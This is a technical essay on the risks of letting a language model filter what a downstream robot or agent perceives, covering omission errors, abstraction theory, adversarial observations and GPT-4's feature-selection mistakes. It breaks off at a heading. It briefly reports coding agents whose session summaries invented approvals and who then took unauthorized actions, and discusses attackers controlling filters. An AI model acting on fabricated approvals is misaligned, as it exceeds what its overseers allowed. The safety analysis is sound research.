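# Risks of letting a language model filter what a downstream agent perceives

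## How a language model comes to decide what an agent sees

In some robots and software agents, a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) first selects the parts of the camera or browser input that bear on the task, and a second component acts on the selection. The selecting model and the tools that carry out its choices are the filter. The acting component is the downstream policy, which may be a motion planner, a controller, a learned robot policy or another language model. Such filters had appeared in robotics research by 2024, and everyday coding agents now also use them to shorten the record of a long session. Filters often raise the share of tasks an agent completes, but they can also remove a fact the agent needs before it acts, and researchers have measured that risk much less than the benefit.

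A small kitchen scene shows the arrangement. A robot arm stands over a table that holds a spoon, a towel, a fork and a spatula, and its instruction is "put spoon on towel". The task comes from Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, who built a filter for robots working at cluttered tables. Call the camera image at time t the observation oₜ and the instruction l. Without a filter, the policy π computes its action from oₜ and l. With a filter f, two steps replace that one:

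ôₜ = f(oₜ, l)

aₜ = π(ôₜ, l)

Here ôₜ is a second image in which bare table replaces the fork and the spatula. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is trained to turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. It always receives ôₜ instead of oₜ.

To produce ôₜ, the system parses the instruction into a safe set (spoon, towel, robot) and uses a second list of likely distractors, such as fork, spatula and knife. A segmentation model, which marks the pixels that match a name, searches the image for every item on both lists. The program subtracts the safe pixels, plus a protective margin around them, from the distractor pixels, and an inpainting model covers the remaining distractor pixels with generated background. In this version, a fixed parsing rule and the segmentation model determine what stays in the image, without a large language model. Most of the other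 systems below use a language model or a vision-language model to make that choice, but the data flow is the same.

### What the policy receives

In the earliest form, the model chooses among named features. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, first turn a scene into a list of object types and colors, then ask GPT-4 whether each one is relevant to the task, and finally make a pixel mask with ones on the relevant objects and zeros everywhere else. The policy receives only the mask, without the instruction. For the kitchen task, the mask could be two white shapes on black. This mapping is a state abstraction, which treats different states of the world as the same by dropping some of their features.

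Other filters keep the picture and edit it. *Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (Mirjalili, Jülg and colleagues, 2025) cuts out the gripper and the target objects and pastes them onto a black background or a colored grid. In *PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025), a fine-tuned vision-language model outputs a set of points. A program then blacks out the image except for a square window around each point, with sides 8% of the image's size, and draws a line suggesting a path for the gripper. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) makes a lighter edit. GPT-4o lists the irrelevant regions, and a program blurs each listed object in turn. The program inpaints only the objects whose blurring changes the robot's predicted motion by more than a threshold, so the policy receives an ordinary-looking photograph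 with some objects missing.

When a planner or controller works from a list of objects instead of an image, the filter can shorten the list. *LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to select the relevant objects and group those that the system can treat as one body. How the system treats the remaining, "pruned" objects depends on the downstream component. In the planner, a pruned object still counts in collision checks but the robot may not move it, so a pruned spatula lying across the spoon would become an obstacle that the robot could not lift away. In the contact-based controller, pruned objects are removed from the physical model. When the downstream policy is a VLA, the system inpaints them.

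Web agents often read a page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its elements. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) numbers the lines of this outline and gives them, along with the task goal, to a small language model, which returns the ranges of lines to keep. The agent receives the shortened outline, with a placeholder giving the number of lines removed.

In the last form, a language model filters the agent's record of the past. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes compaction, in which a model summarizes a conversation that has nearly filled its context window (the text it can take in at once) and the agent continues from the summary. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for robots, which splits the robot's policy in two. The upper half receives the goal, current camera input and a running text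 summary, and writes the next subtask and an updated summary. The lower half receives the subtask, the goal and a short run of recent frames. To make training examples, the researchers told a language model to drop detail that later steps would not need. For example, a light green, a dark blue and a bright yellow bowl become "three bowls", a summary that doesn't help the robot if someone later asks for the blue one.

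### Why builders filter

One reason to filter what an agent sees is that irrelevant objects distract learned policies. Hancock and colleagues report that distractor objects and changed backgrounds cut task success by up to 40%. Filtering can also reduce computing time. With seven objects on the table, the unfiltered controller in tests by Liao and colleagues needed over 4,000 seconds, while the filtered one stayed between about 40 and 135. A third reason is security. Web pages may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions, and a filter can remove that text before the agent reads it.

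### Four kinds of error

An omission removes something the right action depends on, such as the spoon in the kitchen scene. This can happen because the segmentation model handles each name separately, so the same pixels may match both "spoon" and "spatula". If the spoon's pixels match a distractor's name and the safe mask doesn't cover them, subtracting the mask leaves the spoon in the area that the inpainting model paints over. The policy then sees the towel but not the spoon it should put there.

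A false inclusion leaves something irrelevant or harmful in view, as when the spatula is mistaken for the spoon. Song and colleagues guard against this by scoring each candidate. If the model gives the spatula a confidence of 0.6 as "spoon" and 0.9 as "spatula", its genuineness is the difference, 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, and its final score is (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.42. A real spoon, with positive genuineness and decent confidence, should score higher, and only the highest-scoring object stays in the safe set. If the spatula scores highest, it takes the spoon's place, so one wrong ranking can produce both a false inclusion and an omission.

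A distortion puts something false in the observation passed to the agent. The inpainted surface is made up, so if the fork lay across the edge of the towel, the repaired edge may be in the wrong place and the robot may aim at cloth that is not there. Song and colleagues suspect similar artifacts in a related task, carrot on plate, where their filter lowered the success rate. Text filters can also introduce distortions. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites work in which agents' summaries of their own sessions contained approvals unsupported by the history, and some agents then took unauthorized actions.

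The fourth error, the stale filter, occurs when a selection was correct when the system made it but no longer fits the scene. The kitchen system computes its cleaned background from the first frame and blends it into every later one. If someone moves the spoon to where the fork used to lie, the old patch of painted table can hide the spoon.

### Design choices that matter later

A filter that works only at run time can be added to a finished policy. But the policy learned from unedited images, and an edited one may look like nothing in its training data. Hancock and colleagues therefore replace objects with a plausible background, where others black them out. If the filter also processes the training demonstrations, the policy learns to work with masks and black canvases, but it learns nothing from whatever the filter hides. According to Peng and colleagues, a policy fails if the abstraction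 lacks a necessary feature and learns more slowly if the abstraction keeps too much.

How often the filter chooses what to show depends largely on how long each choice takes. The kitchen system takes about 4.9 seconds on the first frame. After that it reuses the cached scene, and each step takes 421 milliseconds, compared with 317 without a filter. Zhang and colleagues report 4 to 6 seconds per query, so they query at a fixed interval and keep the same mask in between. The web filter chooses again at every step, which largely avoids outdated choices but gives it a new chance to err each time. Liao and colleagues query again after a failure, such as when the planner finds no solution within 120 seconds. This can repair an omission that blocks the task, but not one that leaves the task achievable. For example, a controller that pushed its target into place while shoving a pruned object off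 the table would not trigger a new query.

The filtered observation can replace the full one or accompany it. In a footnote, Peng and colleagues mention the second option as the more conservative design, in which the policy learns from both the original and the abstracted state. The policy may then recover from an omission, but some of the distraction and processing that the filter was meant to remove returns. Other designs fall between the two, such as the planner that keeps pruned objects for collision checks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests another, in which the system saves the whole history to a file before summarizing it and tells the agent where the file is. Task scores were no better than with the summary alone.

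| Work | Filter used in | When it selects | What the policy keeps of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | training and run time | relevant features once per task | mask only; full image optional |
| Mirjalili and colleagues | training and run time | first frame, then tracking | gripper and target objects |
| Zhang and colleagues | training and run time | at a fixed interval | windows around chosen points |
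| Hancock and colleagues | run time | once per episode | image minus some distractors |
| Song and colleagues | run time | once per episode | image minus listed distractors |
| Liao and colleagues | run time | at the start; for planner and controller, again after failure | depends on the downstream system |
| Kerboua and colleagues | run time | every step | chosen lines and a count of the rest |

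### Why an omission is hard to notice

The filtered image has the same format as the original and usually looks like a normal scene. It now shows table where the spoon was. A table that never held a spoon could produce the same image, so a policy that works from the image alone cannot distinguish the two cases, however capable it is.

Language models are poor at noticing omissions even when they have the original text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked what was missing. The best model averaged an F1 score of about 71% (the measure penalizes both missed lines and wrongly named ones). When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code changes. Their explanation is that a transformer, the architecture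 behind these models, attends to items in its input, and a gap is not an item it can attend to.

Those models are old by now, but the asymmetry has lasted. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models grade clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight judge setups, the models scored a note with added or altered content below the correct version in 79 to 94% of pairs. When a fact had been removed instead, they did so in 50 to 63% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Neither experiment involved a robot or an agent that had to act, so they are evidence about what models notice, not about harm. But both gave the model the source text, which a downstream policy usually lacks.

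In tests by Fu and colleagues, placeholders marking where text had been deleted raised scores by 35.7% on average. An outside judge cannot add these placeholders because it does not know where the deletions are, but a filter makes the deletions itself and could mark each one. The web filter's placeholder does this in part, giving the number of missing lines but nothing about their content.

Methods for compacting session histories differ in how much they disclose about what was removed. Woolford and Suzuki compared three methods for a coding agent. The default method includes a notice that a summary has replaced the history, but doesn't specify what was left out. Their own method lists the kinds of content removed and explains how to recover them, since they reasoned that an agent unaware of a loss has little reason to look for the missing content. Agents kept to their earlier plan about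 twice as often with this method as with either alternative. The disclosure may not be the reason, though, because the drop when the researchers removed the guidance was too small to be statistically significant. The main comparison also rests on one coding session replayed 35 times per method.

Task scores can also fail to reveal an omission. The robot and web studies above evaluate their filters mainly by how often the agent finishes its task. Salle and colleagues measured both task scores and omissions. For two models with million-token context windows, compacting earlier and more often hardly changed the scores. Yet on a benchmark where agents rebuild existing programs, the first summary had already lost, on average, about one of the three rules against cheating, and later summaries lost more. An agent can rebuild the program without those rules, so losing them need not lower its score.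 Detecting the loss requires measuring the miss rate, which is the share of cases in which the filter removes something the right decision depends on, out of all cases that contain such information.

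## What theory says a policy loses when a feature is hidden

How much harm a given miss rate does depends on what the policy would have done differently had it seen the missing item. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, worked on this question long before anyone used a language model as a filter. Their basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent sees the state s of the world, picks an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value V(s) of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average from state s onward. The action value Q*(s, a) is the average total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

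### Features a policy can do without

In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted state abstractions into five types by what two states must have in common to be merged. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates these types. The strictest merges states only if they have the same rewards and transitions. Looser types require equal action values under every policy, equal optimal action values, or the same best action with the same value. The loosest requires only the same best action. An agent that plans in the merged problem still finds an optimal policy for the original problem under every type except the loosest.

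An abstraction that preserves only the best action may not keep enough information for planning. Suppose two one-way doors lead to two corridors, and the best move inside either corridor is to walk on, but one corridor is ten times as long. The abstraction may merge the corridors, and then a planner standing before the doors cannot tell which door leads to the shorter one. Walsh and colleagues add that methods that search directly for a policy may still work. Similarly, a robot policy that copies demonstrations can learn to walk on without knowing how long either corridor is. The same list of "relevant" objects can therefore be enough for a VLA but too short for a planner.

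Their example is a grid world whose state has four features: two coordinates, a color and a counter. The agent can move, or it can change the color or the counter for a penalty. The counter never matters. An abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action must keep the color, because the penalty for changing the color depends on the current color. One that preserves only the best action and its value needs just the two coordinates. One that preserves only the best action needs a single coordinate, but planning with that coordinate alone gives a worse policy.

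To find such features, Walsh and colleagues first solve a sample of tasks, then keep every feature that mattered in at least one of them. They warn that these features may not be enough if the sample is small or the new task is rare. A language model asked which objects matter relies on general knowledge instead of solving sample tasks, so the guarantee doesn't cover its answer, though the answer may still be right.

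### The bound on lost value

Few real situations match exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, worked out what an agent can lose when an abstraction merges states that are merely similar. If it merges two states only when their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action, then in every state s

V*(s) − V_φ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

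V*(s) is the value of the best policy with a full view. V_φ(s) is the value in the real world of the policy that is best in the merged problem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The denominator is squared because errors accumulate in both the agent's value estimates and its choices. Merging shifts the agent's estimate of an action's value by at most ε/(1 − γ), because small errors about later steps add up. If the agent overestimates one action by that amount and underestimates another by the same amount, it can pick the worse one and lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ). It can repeat this mistake at every step, so the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

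At ε = 0 the loss is zero, which agrees with the exact results. But the bound soon becomes too weak to be useful as ε grows. No agent can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.95, the setting Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, that maximum is 20 and the bound is 800ε, so the bound rules out nothing once ε reaches 0.025. Their bound for states with similar rewards and transitions is far weaker because it grows with the number of states.

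The formula does not depend on how often a state occurs. The worst merged pair sets ε, so if a filter merges a thousand harmless pairs and one dangerous pair, the dangerous pair determines ε, however rare it is. A filter that does well on average can therefore still have no useful guarantee.

Abel and colleagues also ran five small simulated tasks and measured the merged policy's reward, which is closer to task success than to the rate of harmful omissions. In a grid of ten rows and four columns where only height matters, merging each row cuts 40 states to 10 without lowering the reward. In a taxi task with 626 states, the reward held up until ε reached roughly 0.02 to 0.025, then dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the task having a goal, because the policy gets no reward once the abstraction loses something the taxi needs to deliver its passengers. Most robot tasks also have a goal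 and so resemble the taxi task. In a random environment with many nearly optimal policies, the reward declined smoothly.

Merging states also has a benefit that the bound leaves out. An agent with little data has only a few examples of each detailed state, and merging pools them. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh build on this use of abstraction in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and propose a statistical test for choosing how coarse the abstraction should be. A coarse view can thus raise an agent's average score even when it hides something that matters in a few states.

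### From a hidden feature to a hidden state

When a filter merges states that require different actions, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which several states can produce the same observation. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed that confusing just two states can reduce the agent's total reward by an arbitrarily large amount.

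Their example has two states that look identical to the agent, and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and switches to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. The action that gives R in one state gives −R in the other. With R = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an agent that sees the state gets a total discounted reward of 20. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action gets at best 1 on the first step and −1 on every step after that, for a discounted total of −18. The gap is 2γR/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as R grows.

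Such an agent does better by flipping a coin, which earns 0 on average. If it has memory, it can alternate between the two actions, which loses at most the first step and earns at least 18. Memory can help a policy that sees filtered input in the same way, if the hidden feature leaves a trace in earlier frames or in how the world responds. A mask that stays fixed for the whole episode also removes the traces in earlier frames.

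Training the policy with the filter in place doesn't restore the missing state either. Singh and colleagues analyzed what happens when Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, treats observations as states. Under a fixed exploration policy, the estimates for each observation settle on an average over the hidden states, weighted by how often each one produced that observation during training. A hazard that was rare in training therefore barely changes the estimate.

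### A path that may be blocked

A one-step example shows how much reward a policy can lose when a feature is hidden. A robot can take a detour or a direct path, which is clear with probability 0.9 and blocked with probability 0.1. The direct path gives a reward of +1 if it is clear and −20 if it is blocked. The detour gives 0.5 either way. A robot that can see whether the direct path is blocked takes it when it is clear and detours otherwise, for an average reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

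A robot that knows it cannot see the path compares the detour's 0.5 with the average reward for going, 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. It takes the detour and earns 0.5. Now add a filter that removes the obstacle from the image in a share m of the blocked cases, and a robot that takes "no obstacle shown" to mean "clear". It earns

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − m) × 0.5 − 0.1 × m × 20 = 0.95 − 2.05m

At a miss rate of 10%, the robot earns 0.745, still much better than the detour. The break-even miss rate is m = 0.45/2.05, or about 22%. Above that rate, the robot would do better to ignore the filter and always detour. If the filter removes every obstacle, the robot always goes and earns −1.1, which is less than it would earn if it knew it was blind and took the detour.

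At the break-even point, the robot hits an obstacle on about 2.2% of trips. A test of 50 trips would contain no collision about a third of the time, so a filter with no value could pass with a perfect record. Success rates are a poor way to detect this because nine trips in ten have no obstacle for the filter to miss.

False inclusions do much less harm here than hiding a real obstacle. If the filter shows an obstacle on a clear path, the robot takes a needless detour and loses 0.5. If it hides a real one, the robot loses 20.5 compared with taking the detour, 41 times as much. A designer who counts the two errors equally will remove too much from the image.

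The break-even miss rate depends on how common and how harmful the hazard is. Let q be the chance that the path is blocked, G what the robot gains over the detour by going when it is clear, and L what it loses by going when it is blocked. The break-even rate is (1 − q)G/(qL).

| Chance of a blocked path | Reward for hitting the obstacle | Break-even miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20 | 22% |
| 30% | −20 | 5.7% |
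| 10% | −200 | 2.2% |
| 1% | −20 | none: going blind already beats the detour |

The last row also shows how a policy can learn the wrong habit. Suppose the robot trains in a building where 1% of paths are blocked, with a filter that hides every obstacle. It learns that going is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79 on average, so it always goes. If it does the same in a building where 10% of paths are blocked, it averages −1.1.

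The bound by Abel and colleagues is too loose to be useful for this robot. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, going is worth 1 on a clear path and 0 on a blocked one, so a filter that merges the two has ε = 1. For a single step (γ = 0), the bound is then 2, twice the largest possible reward.

### How errors add up over a task

Most tasks take many steps, and how often the filter chooses what to show determines how its misses are spread across them. If it chooses at every step and misses an item 1% of the time, independently each time, the chance of at least one miss in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If it chooses once at the start and keeps the same mask, it misses the item in only 1% of episodes, but in those episodes the item is hidden for all 50 steps.

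Both filters miss the item on an average of half a step per episode, but which is more dangerous depends on the task. The filter that chooses again at each step does harm far more often if a single miss is enough, as when a web agent presses a button it cannot undo. The fixed mask is worse when harm takes several misses in a row, because it misses three in a row in 1% of 50-step episodes, compared with at most about 0.005% if misses are independent. Real filters probably fall between the two, since a shadow that hides the spoon in one frame is usually still there in the next.

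A mistake can also cause further mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies this in policies that learn by copying an expert, as most VLAs do. If the policy has probability δ of picking a different action from the expert in the situations the expert meets, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over T steps the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by at most T²δ. With δ = 0.01 and T = 50, this limit is 25. It would be 0.5 if each mistake affected only one step. The limit grows with the square of the task's length because the first mistake can take the policy into a situation no demonstration covers, where it may go on making mistakes until the end.

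*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems reach this quadratic growth, and gives a milder limit for tasks that allow recovery. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTδ. With u = 3, the limit in the example falls from 25 to 1.5. The milder limit holds only if δ is the error rate in situations the copy itself reaches. The paper's training method, DAgger, therefore trains the copy on those situations. The copy acts, the expert labels the situations it reaches, and the copy trains again on all the data.

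For a filtered policy, this means measuring δ with the filter running. Even then, DAgger is limited if the expert sees the whole scene and the copy does not. In the blocked-path example, the expert goes when the path is clear and detours when it is blocked, but some blocked scenes look clear to the copy. Identical images then have different labels, and more demonstrations cannot resolve the conflict.

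Later work has narrowed the quadratic result without removing this difficulty. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies plain copying with the log loss, which penalizes a policy more the less probability it gives the expert's action. For a deterministic expert and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step, the policy's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only linearly with the task's length. If the total reward stays within a fixed range, the shortfall does not depend on length. The main analysis assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. A filter that hides something the expert reacts to breaks that assumption, because the expert's action is no longer a function of what the learner sees.

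Robots have a further problem because their actions are continuous quantities, such as forces or positions. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic copy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps small disturbances on its own. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that can't be told apart from the demonstrations. Any copy that matches the demonstrations well enough destabilizes one of the two systems. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also treats the discrete results as a poor fit for continuous control.

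Simchowitz and colleagues also found that sufficiently varied demonstrations prevent the exponential growth, and that having the policy commit to four or eight actions at a time helped in their simulations. But if a filter omits something from an image, a robot that commits to eight actions based on that image will carry out all eight without the missing information.

### When an adversary chooses the observation

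The filter's errors so far have been accidental. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models an adversary who chooses the agent's observations to minimize the agent's reward. In its state-adversarial MDP, the world is in state s, but the agent sees ν(s), a state the adversary chooses from a permitted set B(s). The agent bases its action on ν(s), but the world's next state depends on that action and the true state s. An omission attack fits this model if B(s) contains every version of the scene with some of its objects deleted.

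A policy that is optimal with accurate observations can fail completely when an adversary alters them. In a toy world with three states, an adversary who swaps the observations reduces that policy's reward to zero, while an agent that acts at random still earns some reward because its behavior doesn't depend on what it observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that in some of these problems, no policy that uses only the current observation is best in every state, so the agent must give up some value in one state to protect another.

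They do show that the loss is at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that the adversary can cause by switching the observation within B(s). They measure this change by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical behavior to 1 for no overlap. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 762 and the largest possible discounted return is 20, so the limit is informative only if that distance is below about 0.026.

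This result led them to train policies whose actions barely change under small perturbations. A standard agent for the video game Pong fell from the top score of 21 to the bottom score of −21 when an attacker changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, while an agent with the extra training still scored 21. A simulated humanoid's reward fell from about 5,271 to 884 under the strongest attack, while one trained with the more robust version of their method scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 with one. These experiments measured reward under small numerical changes to the input, and none of them deleted an object.

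The remedy doesn't work for omissions. A tiny change in pixel values shouldn't alter what the robot does, but removing an obstacle should. A good policy goes when the path looks clear and detours when it looks blocked, so the total variation distance between its action distributions for the two images is 1. Training the robot to act the same in both cases would mean training it to ignore obstacles or to detour every time. Detouring every time is safe, but earns only 0.5, which the robot could get without seeing either image.

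Memory is a more promising defense. The follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), found that a policy with recurrent memory could be more robust than one that used only the current observation. As in the two-state example, past observations help if the adversary has not altered them in the same way as the current one.

### When the sender never lies

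An attacker who cannot show the agent anything false may still control what it learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, analyze this case with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt and chooses which investigation to run, but must report its result honestly.

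The judge always acquits without an investigation and convicts 30% of the time with a fully revealing one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always returns "guilty" for guilty defendants, and for innocent ones returns "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" otherwise. The result is then "guilty" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Given that result, the probability of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough to convict. So the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

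The prosecutor, as the sender, gets all the benefit of this investigation, and the judge's verdicts are no more accurate than without it. The judge would be right 70% of the time by acquitting everyone. With the investigation, the judge is right in all of the 40% of cases that end in acquittal and in half of the 60% that end in conviction, which is again 70%.

The same calculation applies to the blocked path. Suppose the sender, who controls the filter, wants the robot to go, and the robot knows the filter's rule and reasons correctly. The robot goes only if the chance of an obstacle, given that the image shows none, is at most 1/42. The sender can hide up to about 22% of obstacles, the break-even miss rate from before. At that rate the robot goes on 92.2% of trips instead of 90%, and it earns 0.5, the same as it could earn without a filter. If the robot instead takes every image at face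 value, the sender can hide every obstacle.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that both parties share the same starting beliefs, that the receiver knows how the sender generates information, and that the sender cannot suppress a result after seeing it. Later papers relax these assumptions. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender runs experiments in private and then chooses which results to show, which is closer to an attacker who looks at a scene before deciding what to remove. Under a simple condition, one equilibrium still gives the sender as much as full commitment would. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the judge, doesn't know the prior probability of guilt, much as an attacker may not know how common obstacles are.

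*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the situation closest to a filter that someone may have compromised. In its example, a central bank issues a report that may be the official one or may carry whatever message a political leader wants, each with some probability. A firm must decide how much to invest without knowing which kind it has received. The robot is in a similar position if its filter is perfect except when an attacker controls it, and then always shows a clear path. If the attacker controls the filter on more than about 22% of trips, and the robot cannot tell which ones, the robot does better to ignore the filter.

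### Where real filters depart from the models

In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver knows the sender's rule, but a downstream policy usually has no estimate of its filter's miss rate. A VLA trained on complete images treats the edited image as complete too. Its payoff is then that of the trusting robot, which can fall to −1.1, rather than that of the informed robot, which is never below 0.5. Telling the policy the miss rate would help only if it could use the number, and training on complete images doesn't teach it to do so.

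A state abstraction is also a fixed function, so the same state always gives the same result. A language model can keep the spoon on one call and drop it on the next, even if the state is the same. A stale filter is even less like a state abstraction, because its output also depends on earlier states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume an adversary that depends only on the current state and never changes, which excludes a mask from the first frame. They leave other kinds of adversary to future work.

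Distortions fall outside the abstraction results for another reason. Merging states only loses information, whereas inpainting can also add false information. The state-adversarial model can represent this if B(s) includes the inpainted images, but someone must first specify which images the filter might produce, and nobody has a complete list for a generative model.

The blocked-path calculation also assumes that every obstacle is equally likely to be missed. A filter that reliably shows chairs but often drops glass panels or cables on the floor can have an average miss rate that looks acceptable in a building full of chairs but is far too high in one full of cables. For such a filter, the calculation has to use a separate miss rate for each kind of hazard, weighted by the harm a collision with it would cause.

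None of these results can supply the rates either, because m, δ and ε are inputs to the formulas. The same equations hold whether a filter misses 0.1% of obstacles or 40%.

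## Experiments in which a language model chooses the features a robot learns from

Those rates have to come from experiments. The robot experiments with a language model as the filter start with Peng and colleagues. Their method, language-guided abstraction (LGA), produces the black-and-white masks introduced earlier. They measured how often the robot succeeded but did not report how often GPT-4 omitted something relevant. Their appendix does reproduce enough of GPT-4's answers to count its omissions on some tasks.

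### From an instruction to a mask

LGA first turns the scene into text. In the simulated experiments, the simulator supplies the name, color and exact outline of every object. GPT-4 then judges relevance one feature at a time. Each prompt contains the 29 object types and 81 colors or textures that can occur, the command, and a question about whether the target object could have one particular type or color. GPT-4 reasons step by step and ends with "yes" or "no". Covering both lists takes 110 questions per task.

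For the command "Bring me a letter from the word 'letter'", GPT-4 accepted the letters E, R and T in every texture. An image editor then draws the mask from the accepted features, and a small neural network learns to copy demonstrations from such masks. Training minimizes the average of

‖π(f(s, l)) − a‖²

where f(s, l) is the mask for scene s and command l, and a is the demonstrator's action.

The researchers also used the feature lists to generate training scenes, picking each target object and its texture at random from the lists. If GPT-4 left out an object, no demonstration showed the robot handling it, and the mask also hid it afterwards. The success rates therefore combine the effects of missing demonstrations and masking.

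### Results in simulation

The tasks took place in VIMA, a simulator in which a robot arm moves objects on a table seen from above. Nine were pick-and-place tasks, two required the arm to rotate an object, and two required it to sweep an object without touching another. A scripted expert gave 10 to 50 demonstrations per task, and Peng and colleagues tested each policy on 20 scenes. They compared LGA with policies trained on feature lists written by people, and with ordinary imitation learning, in which the network receives the full image and the command. To strengthen the ordinary imitation baseline, they added noisy copies of its demonstrations.

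At every number of demonstrations, policies trained on selected features succeeded more often than ordinary imitation, and GPT-4's lists worked about as well as the human ones. Policies trained with LGA's masks also did better than ordinary imitation in two kinds of test that differed from training. In four tasks, the test scenes had new textures, such as pink after training on red and blue, or an added distractor. In three more, the training scenes had either a tomato or an apple (or similar pairs), while the test scenes had both and the commands included a new one, "Bring me a fruit". A policy that received only a text encoding of the relevant features did worse than one with a mask, which also shows where the object is.

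Another variant received the raw image as well as the mask, and it also beat ordinary imitation in both kinds of test. But no experiment removed a relevant object from the mask to test whether the policy would find it in the raw image. It is also unclear how the two variants differ, because the main text says the standard LGA network takes only the mask, while the appendix says it takes both images.

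Each policy was tested on only 20 scenes, too few to show much about rare omissions. The scenes held at most four objects, and the simulator outlined them perfectly, which removed a source of error that every real camera has. The first three authors decided which features counted as relevant, and their lists contain mistakes. For "a consonant with a warm color on it", they left out the letter T, which GPT-4 had correctly included.

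### What GPT-4 left out

GPT-4 made a large omission on the same command. The simulator has 28 two-color stripe and polka-dot patterns that contain red or yellow, and GPT-4 accepted only seven of them, a miss rate of 75%. It also answered inconsistently, accepting "dark red and green stripe" but rejecting "red and green stripe". The authors' list includes all 14 polka-dot patterns in this group, while GPT-4's includes two. Peng and colleagues report success rates averaged over all tasks, so their results don't show the effect of this omission.

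For "a vowel with multiple colors", GPT-4 accepted blue swirls and plain yellow but rejected red swirls. Asking about each feature separately makes such inconsistencies more likely, because GPT-4 never compares its answers.

Asking about each object separately also works poorly for commands that compare objects. One command in the user study asked for the letter that comes earliest in the alphabet. GPT-4 accepted A, E, G, M, R and T but rejected V, the last of the available letters, even though V is the right answer when it is the only letter on the table. Accepting every letter would not solve the task either, because the policy can't determine from a mask with two white letters which one to take.

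The wording of the prompt could also cause the model to hide obstacles. In "sweep the block without touching the pan", the mask must show the pan, but the question in the printed prompt is whether the *target* object could be a pan. A model that reads the question literally should answer "no" and hide the pan.

These tests used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would probably judge stripes and polka dots more consistently. The risks from asking separate questions and from the prompt's wording don't depend on the model's age.

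### Correcting the list by hand

A person can check the model's list of features before training starts. Peng and colleagues had 18 participants choose the relevant features both by typing them into an empty file and by editing a file that already held GPT-4's answers. Half the participants began with each method. Editing took significantly less time than starting from scratch (p < 0.001). LGA without a person in the loop required no human time, and its policies succeeded about as often as those trained on the edited lists.

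The researchers still recommend human correction for high-stakes decisions and for personal preferences. Their study measured editing time and policy success, but not how many of GPT-4's omissions the participants caught. To restore the missing warm colors, for example, a participant would have had to compare GPT-4's 22 entries with the full list of textures.

### When the label is wrong

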